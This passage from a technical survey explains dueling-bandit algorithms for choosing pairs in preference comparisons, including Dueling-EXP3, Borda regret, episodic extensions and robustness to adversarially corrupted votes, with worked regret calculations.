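Their second method uses two ordinary bandit learners, one to choose the item on the left and one to choose the item on the right. A learner receives a loss of 1 if its item loses the vote and 0 if it wins. Ailon and colleagues had proposed this arrangement in 2014 under the name Sparring. It did best in their experiments, but they could only conjecture a guarantee.

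The regret of the pair follows directly from the regret of the two learners. Write $x_t$ for the left item and $y_t$ for the right item, and take any fixed item $k$ as the benchmark. If the left learner had shown $k$, it would have lost with probability $P(y_t,k)$. The expected regrets of the two learners are therefore

$$R_{\text{left}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[P(y_t,x_t)-P(y_t,k)\right],\qquad R_{\text{right}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[P(x_t,y_t)-P(x_t,k)\right].$$

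Now add them. One of the two items always wins, so $P(y_t,x_t)+P(x_t,y_t)=1$. For the same reason, $P(y_t,k)=1-P(k,y_t)$ and $P(x_t,k)=1-P(k,x_t)$. This leaves

$$R_{\text{left}}+R_{\text{right}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[P(k,x_t)+P(k,y_t)-1\right]=2\,\mathbb{E}[R_T(k)],$$

where $R_T(k)$ is the dueling regret measured against $k$. The dueling regret is the average of the two learners' regrets, so any limit on theirs is also a limit on it. The proof never uses the assumption that $P$ stays the same, and it still works if $P$ changes in every round.

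Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.7, and B beats C with probability 0.8. If in one round the left learner shows B and the right learner shows C, the left learner loses with probability 0.2. It would have lost with probability 0.3 if it had shown A, so its regret is −0.1. The right learner loses with probability 0.8 and would have lost with probability 0.4 if it had shown A, so its regret is 0.4. The average regret is 0.15, which is also the average of the gaps of B and C.

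### Why steady raters still look like an adversary

The difficulty is that each learner's losses depend on what the other shows. In the earlier matrix, A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. While the right learner shows C, the left learner wins 90% of rounds with B and only 51% with A. If the right learner then settles on A, B wins 49% of the time and A wins 50%. The left learner's better choice has changed from B to A, even though users' preferences are the same.

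Many bandit algorithms average each item's past results and assume that its true average is fixed. Their guarantees do not apply here, because B's early wins against C are weak evidence of how it will do against A. Ailon and colleagues avoided this problem in another algorithm, Doubler, by freezing one side's strategy for long stretches while the other side learned.

The problem is milder if every item has a utility $u_i$ and $P(i,j)=(1+u_i-u_j)/2$. Changing the opponent then raises or lowers every item's chance of winning by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Earlier work that used two learners to get logarithmic regret relied on this assumption. Saha and Gaillard's method requires only a Condorcet winner, but each of its learners must handle losses that an adversary might have chosen.

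They use an algorithm that Zimmert and Seldin introduced in *Tsallis-INF* (2018). It estimates the total loss $\hat L_k$ that each item would have had if the learner had shown it in every round. The learner sees the loss of only the item it showed, so it divides that loss by the probability of showing the item, just as PP-Rank weights votes on rare pairs more heavily. In the version that the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) describes, the learner then chooses the probabilities $p_k$ that minimise

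$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\hat L_k-4\sqrt t\,\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sqrt{p_k}.$$

The first term favours items with low losses, and the second spreads the choices out. The solution is

$$p_k=\frac{4t}{(\hat L_k-c)^2},$$

where $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

If one of two items has an estimated loss $\sqrt t$ higher than the other's, it still has about a one-in-three chance of appearing. This is sensible because luck alone could easily produce such a difference. If the difference grows by 0.1 per round, the weaker item's chance falls to about 3% after 10,000 rounds and 0.04% after a million.

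### Two guarantees from one algorithm

Both guarantees come from one inequality, which holds for any sequence of losses. Leaving out smaller terms, each learner's regret against item $k^*$ is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k\neq k^*}\sqrt{\frac{p_t(k)}{t}},$$

where $p_t(k)$ is the learner's probability of showing item $k$ in round $t$.

When preferences are arbitrary, we can use only the fact that the probabilities add up to one. The square roots of $K$ such numbers add up to at most $\sqrt K$, so round $t$ contributes at most $\sqrt{K/t}$, and $T$ rounds contribute at most $2\sqrt{KT}$. With the smaller terms included, Saha and Gaillard's bound on the dueling regret is $4\sqrt{KT}+1$.

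With fixed preferences and a Condorcet winner, we also know the regret exactly. It is the sum of $p_t(k)\Delta_k$ over all rounds and weak items, where $p_t(k)$ now stands for the average of the two learners' probabilities. If we write the regret as $2R_T-R_T$, apply the inequality to the first part and use the exact value for the second, we get

$$R_T\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k\neq i^*}\left[2\sqrt{\frac{p_t(k)}{t}}-p_t(k)\Delta_k\right]\le\sum_{k\neq i^*}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{\Delta_k t}\approx\sum_{k\neq i^*}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_k}.$$

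The second step holds because the expression in brackets is never larger than $1/(\Delta_k t)$, whatever the probability. The full guarantee is

$$\sum_{k\neq i^*}\frac{4\ln T+12}{\Delta_k}+4\ln T+\frac{1}{\Delta_{\min}}+\frac32\sqrt K+8.$$

It has no squared gap in its main term and no extra factor of $K$. A similar argument applies when raters are stochastic and an adversary corrupts some of their answers.

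The table applies the guarantees to one million rounds, assuming the winner beats every other item 60% of the time and the others are evenly matched.

| | 10 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, expected regret | 90,000 | 99,000 |
| Elimination, guarantee with $\delta$ at 5% | 34,000 | Worse than random pairs |
| Two learners, guarantee for fixed preferences | 6,100 | 67,000 |
| Two learners, guarantee for arbitrary preferences | 12,600 | 40,000 |
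| Lower bound for large $T$ | 310 | 3,400 |

When preferences are fixed, both guarantees for the two learners hold, so the smaller one applies. With 100 items, the logarithmic guarantee is still not the smaller one after a million rounds, but its advantage grows with time. With ten items and 100 million rounds, it is only 7,800, compared with 126,000 for the other. For ten items, the logarithmic guarantee is also about 20 times the lower bound, so "optimal" here describes how regret grows, not the constants.

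The service does not have to know whether preferences are fixed, because the algorithm is the same in both cases. But the guarantees limit only the expected regret, so a single run can do worse. Saha and Gaillard cite a proof that, for ordinary bandits, no algorithm can achieve the best rates in both cases with high probability, and say it extends to dueling bandits.

The logarithmic guarantee also needs a unique Condorcet winner. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) points out that the web-search dataset MSLR-WEB10k has none. On such data, the $4\sqrt{KT}+1$ guarantee still holds, measured against the best fixed item in hindsight.

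Akash and colleagues extend the method to services that show several items and see only which one the user picks. Their algorithm fills half the slots with copies of one item and half with copies of another. With four slots, the copies also compete with each other, which shrinks every gap by a third, but the regret grows at the same rates as before. They prove lower bounds with the same rates, so in their model, showing more than two items can improve the guarantee by at most a constant factor. A real service would be unlikely to show the same answer twice, so the result is useful mainly for showing how little the extra slots help.

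### Tests with simulated users and an AI judge

Saha and Gaillard compared the two-learner method with four earlier algorithms on simulated votes, using ten items and averaging over 20 runs. Four of the preference matrices followed Bradley-Terry and two were more general. Their method usually had the lowest regret, although Double Thompson Sampling came close in some cases. They did not test their elimination method.

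These results are encouraging, but they don't test the logarithmic guarantee thoroughly. In two of the four Bradley-Terry matrices, several items tie for first place, so there is no Condorcet winner and the guarantee does not apply. In the hardest of the four, the best item beats the runner-up 53% of the time, and that pair accounts for 40% of the sum of $1/\Delta_i$. The items also have a consistent order in all four matrices, so there are none of the cycles that make the left learner's best choice depend on the right learner.

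A single best model may also be the wrong goal if one model is better at medical questions and another at programming. *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives each model a score that depends on the prompt. If $x$ is a list of numbers describing the prompt and $\theta_i$ is a list of weights for model $i$, the model's score is $x^\top\theta_i$. The difference between two models' scores determines the probability that each wins the vote, as in Bradley-Terry. In the first stage, the method sometimes compares a random pair and otherwise compares the model that seems best for the prompt with a random opponent. In the second stage, it always compares the model that seems best with a random opponent.

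Lu and colleagues tested their method on five language models: LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. The prompts were 100 anatomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. GPT-4, rather than human raters, made all the comparisons. They averaged the results over 50 runs of 5,000 rounds each, with the first stage taking up the first 3,000 rounds. Their method did well on both regret and accuracy. A version that never stopped trying random pairs estimated the scores more accurately in the end but had much higher regret. GPT-4o mini ranked first, with GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 ahead of Alpaca and LLaMA-1.

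However, their regret is not comparable with Condorcet regret. It is an average per round, in units of score, and it counts only the model that the method estimates to be best. It leaves out the random opponent, even though a user would have to read that model's answer too. If the other four models each had a gap of 0.1, random opponents alone would add 250 to the Condorcet regret over 5,000 rounds, and the total would keep growing at the same rate.

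The theory also does not cover a test this short. For five models, with any pair allowed and the exploration rate that Lu and colleagues recommend, their guarantee requires a first stage on the order of 40 million rounds or more. The method's good results after 3,000 rounds suggest that this requirement is far stricter than necessary, but those results come from one set of questions and one AI judge.

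## Choosing pairs when preferences change arbitrarily

A live service may have different users in the evening than in the morning, and the same users may want different things next year. To allow for any such change, the most general model gives each round $t$ its own preference matrix $P_t$, which need not resemble the matrix of any other round.

### A benchmark for changing preferences

A Condorcet winner is a poor benchmark in this model, because one item would have to beat all the others in every round. Akash and colleagues assume this in their Condorcet guarantee for changing preferences. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, reject the assumption because it rules out much of the change that the model is meant to allow. They use Borda scores instead. With $K$ items, the score of item $i$ in round $t$ is

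$$b_t(i)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}P_t(i,j).$$

Every matrix gives every item a Borda score, so some item always has the highest total over the run, although several may tie. Suppose half the rounds come from daytime users and half from evening users:

| | A over B | A over C | B over C | Borda scores of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Evening | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 |
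| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 |

A is the Condorcet winner during the day and B is in the evening, so no item beats all the others throughout. A has the highest average Borda score, so it becomes the benchmark. In this example A also wins every contest in the averaged matrix, but averaged matrices can contain cycles.

If $i^*$ is the item with the highest total score and the learner shows $x_t$ and $y_t$ in round $t$, the Borda regret is

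$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[b_t(i^*)-\frac{b_t(x_t)+b_t(y_t)}{2}\right].$$

The benchmark is one fixed item, so a learner can beat it. Showing only A by day and only B in the evening would give an average regret of −0.05 per round.

### Dueling-EXP3

A vote compares two items, but a Borda score averages over all opponents. Saha and colleagues solve this with Dueling-EXP3, which adapts a standard bandit algorithm for arbitrary losses. It keeps a probability $q_t(i)$ for each item, starting with equal probabilities, and repeats four steps:

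1. Draw the left item $x_t$ and the right item $y_t$ independently from $q_t$. They may be the same item.
2. Show the pair and set $o_t$ to 1 if the left item wins and to 0 otherwise.
3. Give the left item an estimated score of
$$\tilde s_t(x_t)=\frac{o_t}{K\,q_t(x_t)\,q_t(y_t)}$$
and every other item an estimate of zero.
4. Add up each item's estimates so far and set
$$q_{t+1}(i)=(1-\gamma)\,\frac{e^{\eta\sum_{\tau\le t}\tilde s_\tau(i)}}{\sum_k e^{\eta\sum_{\tau\le t}\tilde s_\tau(k)}}+\frac{\gamma}{K}.$$

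The learning rate $\eta$ controls how strongly the estimates affect the probabilities. The exploration rate $\gamma$ is the share of draws made uniformly at random from the items, regardless of the estimates.

Although most estimates are zero, they are right on average. The algorithm shows $i$ on the left and $j$ on the right with probability $q_t(i)q_t(j)$, and $i$ then wins with probability $P_t(i,j)$. The expected estimate is therefore

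$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}q_t(i)\,q_t(j)\,\frac{P_t(i,j)}{K\,q_t(i)\,q_t(j)}=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}P_t(i,j).$$

This is the Borda score with the item itself included among its opponents. Including it keeps the items in the same order and multiplies the differences between their scores by $(K-1)/K$. Each round's estimate is unbiased for that round's matrix, so the running totals are also unbiased however the preferences change.

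### Where the variance comes from

Suppose there are ten items, the run lasts one million rounds, and $\gamma$ is 0.028, the theoretically recommended value. Item A beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the algorithm has put almost all the probability on it. Each of the other nine still has a 0.28% chance of being picked in each draw. In 95% of rounds, A is paired with itself, and its estimate is either 0 or about 0.1. In another 2.5% of rounds, A is on the left against a different item, and its estimate is 36 if it wins. The estimates average 0.59, which is correct, but nearly all of that average comes from these rare wins.

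The regret depends on the average squared estimate, with each item weighted by its probability:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K}q_t(i)\,\tilde s_t(i)^2\right]\le\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{1}{q_t(j)}\le\frac{K}{\gamma}.$$

In an ordinary bandit problem, the corresponding quantity is at most $K$, because the weight $q_t(i)$ cancels the small probability of showing item $i$. The same cancellation happens here, but the small probability of showing the opponent remains. The Borda score gives every opponent equal weight, whereas a learner that has found good items rarely shows the bad ones. Uniform exploration limits how large the quantity can get by keeping every probability at least $\gamma/K$.

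Leaving aside the factor between the two versions of the Borda score, the standard analysis of exponential weights then gives

$$R_T\le\gamma T+\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta KT}{\gamma}.$$

The three terms are the cost of random draws, the cost of learning slowly and the cost of noise. More exploration reduces the noise but adds random draws. Saha and colleagues set $\gamma=\sqrt{\eta K}$, which makes these two costs equal. This choice also means that one vote can multiply an item's exponential weight by at most $e$, or about 2.7. Setting $\eta=(\ln K/(T\sqrt K))^{2/3}$ then makes all three terms equal to $(K\ln K)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Converting back to the usual Borda score at most doubles their sum, so

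$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le 6\,(K\ln K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

With ten items and one million rounds, each term is about 28,500 and the bound is about 171,000. For ten items the conversion factor is 10/9 instead of 2, which lowers the bound to about 95,000.

The published bound isn't useful for short runs. Regret can't exceed 1 per round, and with ten items the bound is above that until about 5,000 rounds. Choosing pairs at random has an expected regret of at most 0.5 per round, because the average Borda score of all items is always one half. The bound doesn't fall below 0.5 until about 40,000 rounds.

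Saha and colleagues also give a version whose regret, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is of the same order apart from logarithmic factors. It adds a bonus of $\beta/q_t(i)$ to each item's estimate in every round, where $\beta$ is a small constant. The bonus is larger for items that rarely appear, which makes a good item's total less likely to end up far too low by chance. With their constants and $\delta$ at 5%, the regret bound for ten items and one million rounds is about 370,000.

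### Why learning has to be paid for

No algorithm can improve on the $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ rate in general. Saha and colleagues prove this with a matrix in which half the items are good and half are bad. Items in the same half are evenly matched, and a good item beats a bad one 90% of the time. They pick one good item and raise its chance of beating each bad item to $0.9+\varepsilon$. This raises its Borda score by about $\varepsilon/2$ and makes it the only Borda winner.

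Votes between two good items can't show which one is special, because all of these contests are even. Only a contest between a good item and a bad one is informative, and each of these adds about 0.2 to the regret. The learner needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ of them for each good item, so finding the winner costs about $K/\varepsilon^2$. If it settles on any other good item instead, it loses about $\varepsilon$ per round, or $\varepsilon T$ in total, leaving out constants. The hardest case is $\varepsilon=(K/T)^{1/3}$, where both options cost

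$$K^{1/3}T^{2/3}.$$

For ten items and one million rounds, $\varepsilon$ is 0.022 and the regret is about 21,500. Dueling-EXP3 therefore has the best possible rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. The constants are much less tight, since the proof gives a lower bound of only about 240 for this example.

This problem does not arise with only two items, because the informative comparison is the one between them, and it adds little regret when they are close. Saha and colleagues put the regret for two items on the order of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between them.

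### The benchmark sets the rate

The matrix in this proof never changes, so the $T^{2/3}$ rate does not come from changing preferences. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) also proves a $T^{2/3}$ lower bound for fixed preferences, in a model that describes the items by lists of features.

The two-learner method of Saha and Gaillard also allows preferences to change arbitrarily, but its regret grows only as $\sqrt{KT}$. For ten items and one million rounds, that is about 3,200, compared with about 21,500 for Borda regret, again ignoring constants. Halving the average regret per round takes four times as many rounds at the $\sqrt{KT}$ rate and eight times as many at the $T^{2/3}$ rate.

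Saha and Gaillard measure how a fixed item would have done in duels with the items the learner showed, while Borda regret measures how it would have done against every item, including those the learner no longer shows. In the matrix with good and bad items, the special item only draws with the other good ones. A learner that settles on one of those others therefore has no further regret under Saha and Gaillard's benchmark, even though it hasn't found the special item. Its Borda regret still grows by about $\varepsilon/2$ per round, because the special item would do slightly better against the bad items, which the learner no longer shows.

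The two benchmarks can favour different items, so a smaller regret does not mean a better service. In the example from the beginning, A beats B and C 51% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. Over a million rounds, showing only A gives no duel regret and a Borda regret of 185,000, while showing only B gives a duel regret of 10,000 and no Borda regret.

The duel benchmark seems more sensible when the bad items are in the pool only by accident. A service that would never show them to users could also leave them out of the pool. In the matrix with good and bad items, the remaining items would then all be tied, leaving nothing to learn. Borda regret makes more sense when the pool represents the competition an item will face.

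More informative votes could also reduce regret. Saha and colleagues mention an earlier model of changing preferences in which every item has a utility and the learner sees both the winner and the difference between the two items' utilities. Regret in that model grows as $\sqrt{KT}$. Saha and colleagues leave open whether a learner that sees only winners can achieve this rate when preferences follow a score model, such as Plackett-Luce, whose scores change every round.

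### When one item stays ahead

Preferences may change greatly without changing which item is best. Saha and colleagues describe this case with a fixed-gap condition. After every round, the same item's average Borda score so far must be at least $\Delta$ higher than every other item's. In the day and evening example, A meets the condition with $\Delta=0.1$ if the rounds alternate and a daytime user comes first. If an evening user comes first, B leads after the first round and the condition fails.

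Their algorithm for this setting, Borda-Confidence-Bound, shows two different items chosen uniformly at random in every round. It estimates each item's average score and puts an interval around it of

$$\pm\,2\sqrt{\frac{K\ln(2KT/\delta)}{t}} .$$

When one item's interval lies entirely above all the others, the algorithm shows only that item for the rest of the run. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its regret is at most

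$$\frac{64K}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{2KT}{\delta}.$$

Active Ranking drops items one by one, but this algorithm has to keep measuring every item because an item's early results are not evidence about its score under later preferences. Dropping items would also do little to reduce regret, because each estimate would still need a random opponent, and showing that opponent adds regret.

Suppose the best of ten models beats each of the others 60% of the time and the others are evenly matched, which makes the Borda gap 0.11. In a run of one million rounds with $\delta$ at 5%, the algorithm would typically stop exploring after about 257,000 rounds, with a regret of about 26,000. The formal bound is slightly over one million, so it is uninformative for a run of this length.

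The same argument about good and bad items gives a lower bound of order $K/\Delta^2$ for this setting. An ordinary bandit problem with a fixed gap has regret of order $K/\Delta$, apart from logarithms. The guarantee also depends on the best item staying ahead until the end, because the algorithm never changes its choice once made, as with the elimination methods.

Akash and colleagues propose SA-MiDEX, a safer algorithm for services that don't know whether preferences will change. It can also handle more than two items per round. It starts as if preferences were fixed and gradually drops weak items, while checking whether the votes differ from what fixed preferences would produce by more than chance would explain. If they do, it switches permanently to a method similar to Dueling-EXP3. Its regret grows roughly with the logarithm of $T$ when preferences are fixed, and as $T^{2/3}$ when they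 change arbitrarily. Because the switch is permanent, a short disturbance could leave the service with the slower method for the rest of the run.

### When one choice affects the next

In a conversation, the answers a user sees now influence what they ask next. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) extends Borda regret to such cases. Each of $T$ episodes has $H$ steps. At every step, the learner observes one of $S$ states, such as the topic of the conversation, shows a pair of items and sees which one wins. The pair may affect the next state. Preferences can differ between states and change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. The benchmark is the best fixed policy, where a policy sets the probability of showing each pair in each state.

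Dueling-EXP3 can't simply run in each state, because its independent draws would change which states come next. Suppose a policy shows item 1 against itself half the time and item 2 against itself the other half, so it never shows item 1 against item 2. If the learner drew each side independently with the same probabilities, it would show that pair a quarter of the time in each order, which might lead to a different state.

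Tsuchiya and colleagues therefore choose probabilities for whole pairs. In each state that the learner reaches, it shows a uniformly random pair with a small probability $\rho$, and it estimates the Borda scores only from these comparisons. States that the learner rarely reaches would give very noisy estimates, so the algorithm considers only policies that already include the random comparisons. The probability of reaching a state then cancels in the analysis, and the regret is at most about

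$$\frac{H\ln(SK^2)}{\eta}+\frac{\eta SKT}{2\rho}+\rho H^2T.$$

The regret again comes from slow learning, noise and random comparisons. Balancing these three sources gives a regret of order $(H^3SK)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With one step and one state, this matches the rate of Dueling-EXP3. Tsuchiya and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound.

If the pair does not affect the next state, every state is a separate dueling bandit and the regret rate falls to $(H^2SK)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With five steps, 50 states, ten items and one million episodes, regret is about 232,000 in this case and 397,000 in the general case, ignoring constant factors. The higher rate is unavoidable in the general case because an informative comparison can also lead to a bad state. A user who sees a poor answer may spend the rest of the conversation trying to correct it, so one comparison can add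 regret at every remaining step.

The algorithm solves an optimisation problem over all states in every episode. Tsuchiya and colleagues propose a second algorithm that updates each state separately. Its bound is worse by a factor of $H^{1/3}K^{2/3}$, but it ran 5 to 17 times faster in their tests. When the learner does not know how pairs affect the next state, both algorithms have extra regret that grows more slowly than $T^{2/3}$.

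In simulations with three steps, six states and six items, the regret of the slower algorithm grew as $T^{0.65}$, close to the predicted exponent of 0.67. These simulations kept the preferences fixed during each run, so they test the growth rate but not how the algorithm responds to changing preferences. The model also assumes a vote at every step, so it does not cover raters who choose the better of two complete conversations.

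### Which changes in raters fit the model

As examples of changing preferences, Saha and colleagues give tastes in films that depend on the hour and websites whose relevance changes unpredictably, but they do not measure either. The model suits changes that come from outside the service, such as a news event, a new group of users or a different mix of questions at weekends.

The guarantees assume that the whole sequence of preference matrices is fixed before the run begins, so they do not cover users whose preferences change because of what the service showed them. If users tire of a writing style because the algorithm has shown it too often, their preferences depend on the algorithm's choices. Tsuchiya and colleagues allow for some of these reactions through the states, but only within an episode. Their model does not cover a person who tires of a style over many conversations.

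The model is too pessimistic when preferences change gradually, because it allows the matrix to reverse overnight even though last week's votes would still be a good guide to today's. With ten items and a planned run of one million rounds, Dueling-EXP3 makes at least one uniformly random draw in about 6% of rounds, and it continues to do so even if preferences never change. The lower bound also comes from an unusual matrix, in which the best items differ only in how they do against bad ones. When the best items also differ in direct contests with each other, a learner can tell them apart without showing bad items.

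But the benchmark can be too easy, as in the earlier example of users who switch from long answers to short ones. Saha and colleagues left regret against a changing benchmark for later work. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) has since studied changing preferences with a weighted version of the Borda score.

A service can check its own votes for drift before it commits to constant exploration. If a pair of models gets 10,000 votes a month from randomly chosen users, a fall in one model's win rate from 60% to 58% from one month to the next is almost three standard errors and unlikely to be luck. The service should check each type of prompt separately, because a change in what users ask can shift the overall win rate even if their preferences on each type stay the same.

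## Choosing pairs when some answers are corrupted

A live service may have mostly honest raters and a few who vote falsely to help one model. A method for fully arbitrary preferences would cover this case, but Saha and colleagues showed that its regret can grow as $T^{2/3}$. The corruption setting is less pessimistic because it assumes that honest preferences stay fixed and that the adversary has a limited budget $C$. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced this setting for ordinary bandits, motivated by click fraud and fake reviews.

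*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) points out that even a few corrupted answers can ruin a method designed for honest raters, because the adversary can get the best item eliminated. Take Saha and Gaillard's elimination method with ten models, where the best beats each of the others 60% of the time and the others are evenly matched. Suppose an adversary makes the best model lose every comparison with one rival. With $\delta$ at 5%, the method drops the best model after about 53 of these comparisons, around round 2,400. The adversary has to flip only about 32 of those votes, because the best model would have lost the other comparisons anyway. The method never brings a model back, so after one million rounds its regret is almost 100,000, the largest possible in this example.

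### What the budget counts

Researchers define the budget in different ways, and the same value of $C$ can give one adversary far more power than another. Saha and Gaillard use

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k\neq i^*}\left|o_t(i^*,k)-\tilde o_t(i^*,k)\right|,$$

where $o_t(i^*,k)$ is 1 if the Condorcet winner $i^*$ would honestly beat item $k$ in round $t$ and 0 if it would lose, and $\tilde o_t$ is the result after the adversary's changes. The sum includes pairs that the learner never shows. The adversary has to act before the learner draws the pair, so with ten models it may have to alter nine results to be sure of changing one vote. Altering results between two weaker models costs nothing, because the budget counts only the winner's results.

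Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, consider a stronger adversary, who sees the two responses and the honest vote before deciding whether to flip it. They argue that this setting is closer to real attacks. Here $C$ is the maximum number of flipped votes. *Attack and Defense on Dueling Bandits* (2025) also lets the adversary act after the learner has chosen a pair, and adds that altering results in advance wastes effort on pairs the learner doesn't show.

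Regret also depends on whether it is computed from the honest preferences or the altered ones. Suppose honest users prefer A to B with probability 0.6, but an adversary lowers this to 0.3 for one round. If the learner shows only B in that round, its regret against A is 0.1 on the honest preferences and −0.2 on the altered ones. A service should care about the honest figure, because users still had to read the worse answer. Saha and Gaillard bound regret on the honest preferences, as do Di and colleagues.

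Saha and Gaillard mention a bound on corrupted regret for ordinary bandits that grows only with $\sqrt C$. For the ten models above, with $C$ at 100,000, that formula gives about 12,000, ignoring constants, but the true regret could be many times larger.

### The two-learner method under corruption

Saha and Gaillard's two-learner method works here without any changes, and it doesn't need to know $C$. Its basic inequality holds for any sequence of losses, including losses from altered votes. Write $R_T$ for the true regret against the Condorcet winner and $\tilde R_T$ for the corrupted one. The two differ by at most $C$. The argument for steady raters wrote the regret as $2R_T-R_T$ and used its exact value for the second part. With altered votes, it becomes

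$$\tilde R_T=2\tilde R_T-\tilde R_T\le 2\tilde R_T-R_T+C .$$

The rest of the argument is the same and limits $\tilde R_T$ to the old guarantee plus $C$. Converting from corrupted to true regret adds another $C$, so

$$R_T\le\sum_{k\neq i^*}\frac{4\ln T+12}{\Delta_k}+2C+\text{smaller terms}.$$

The method's guarantee for arbitrary preferences limits the corrupted regret to $4\sqrt{KT}+1$, so the true regret is at most $4\sqrt{KT}+1+C$. This second bound is the smaller one when $C$ is large.

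Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021), in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*, had earlier proposed a method that also works without knowing $C$. According to Saha and Gaillard, its regret is at most of order

$$\frac{K^2C}{\Delta_{\min}}+\sum_{k\neq i^*}\frac{K^2}{\Delta_k^2}\ln\frac{K}{\Delta_k}+\sum_{k\neq i^*}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_k}.$$

With ten models and gaps of 0.1, each unit of corruption adds about 1,000 to this bound, ignoring constants, compared with 2 for the two-learner method. The older guarantee has the advantage of holding with high probability instead of only on average.

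Saha and Gaillard tested their method on simulated votes, flipping each vote at random with probability 20% or 40%. Every algorithm did worse as the share of flips rose, and theirs had the lowest regret. But random flips do much less damage than an adversary who chose which votes to flip could do, because they only shrink the gaps, as careless clicking does. If the best of the ten models wins 60% of its comparisons when no votes are flipped, it still wins 56% when a fifth of all votes are flipped. The ordinary guarantee then applies with a gap of 0.06, which limits the true regret to about 17,000 over one million rounds, despite some 200,000 flipped votes.

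In 2025, Liu, Wang and Fang proved a bound of order $K\ln T/\Delta+C/\Delta$ for ordinary bandits with an unknown $C$, using a method that is quick to compute. Their method could not simply replace the two learners, because every departure from fixed reward probabilities counts as corruption in its guarantee, and in a duel those probabilities shift whenever the other learner changes its choice.

### Giving less weight to uncertain comparisons

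Di and colleagues cover the case where the service keeps generating new responses to new prompts, which the finite methods can't handle. Each response $a$ to a prompt $x$ has a known list of $d$ features, $\phi(x,a)$, and its score is $\theta^\top\phi(x,a)$ for some unknown weights $\theta$. The difference between two responses' scores determines the probability of each vote, as in a reward model.

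A flipped vote does the most harm where there are few other votes. Suppose 10,000 comparisons show how raters feel about length, but only ten show how they feel about humour. One flipped vote changes the observed share of wins by 0.0001 for length and by 0.1 for humour. The algorithm, called RCDB, therefore gives less weight to votes on differences that it knows little about. If $\phi_i$ is the difference between the features of the two responses in round $i$, each round has four steps:

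1. Fit the scores by weighted maximum likelihood, which means solving
$$\lambda\theta+\sum_{i<t}w_i\left(\sigma(\phi_i^\top\theta)-o_i\right)\phi_i=0 .$$
Here $o_i$ is the vote that the learner received, $\sigma$ turns a score difference into a probability, and $\lambda$ is a small penalty on large weights.
2. Work out the uncertainty of every possible pair,
$$u=\sqrt{\phi^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}\phi},\qquad \Sigma_t=\lambda I+\kappa\sum_{i<t}w_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top .$$
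The matrix $\Sigma_t$ records how much evidence there is about each kind of difference, and $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of $\sigma$ over the possible score differences.
3. Show the pair with the highest total of its two estimated scores plus $\beta u$. The bonus $\beta u$ favours pairs that would provide new information.
4. Give the new vote the weight $w_t=\min(1,\alpha/u_t)$, where $u_t$ is the uncertainty of the pair shown.

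For example, with five features, scores between −1 and 1, and $C = 100$, the recommended $\alpha$ is 0.069. If two responses differ by one unit in a feature that no earlier pair has tested, the vote between them gets a weight of 0.07. After 1,000 votes on that feature alone, a new vote gets a weight of 0.32, and after about 3,700 it gets full weight. If $C$ is 1,000 instead, a new vote gets full weight only after almost 400,000 votes.

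The weights limit how far flipped votes can shift the estimate. In the proof's error measure, one flipped vote can shift it by at most $w_tu_t$, which never exceeds $\alpha$, so all the flipped votes together can shift it by at most $\alpha C$. Di and colleagues set $\alpha=\sqrt d/(C\sqrt\kappa)$, which makes this bound $\sqrt{d/\kappa}$ however large $C$ is. In the example, the bound is 6.9, compared with an allowance of 28.9 for ordinary noise over one million rounds with $\delta$ at 5%.

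The algorithm can't tell which votes are false, so it also gives honest votes less weight. This slows learning, which is why $C$ still appears in the regret. With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

$$\frac{d\sqrt T}{\kappa}+\frac{dC}{\kappa}.$$

This regret is in units of score. In each round, it adds up how far each of the two responses falls short of the best response to that prompt.

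Di and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, so no method can do better in general. For the corruption term, they use an example with $d$ items, one of which is better than the rest. The adversary replaces the result with a coin toss the first $C$ times the best item appears. Two items appear per round, so after $dC/4$ rounds at least half the items have appeared fewer than $C$ times. If the best item is one of these, the learner has no information about it yet, and the regret is already of order $dC$.

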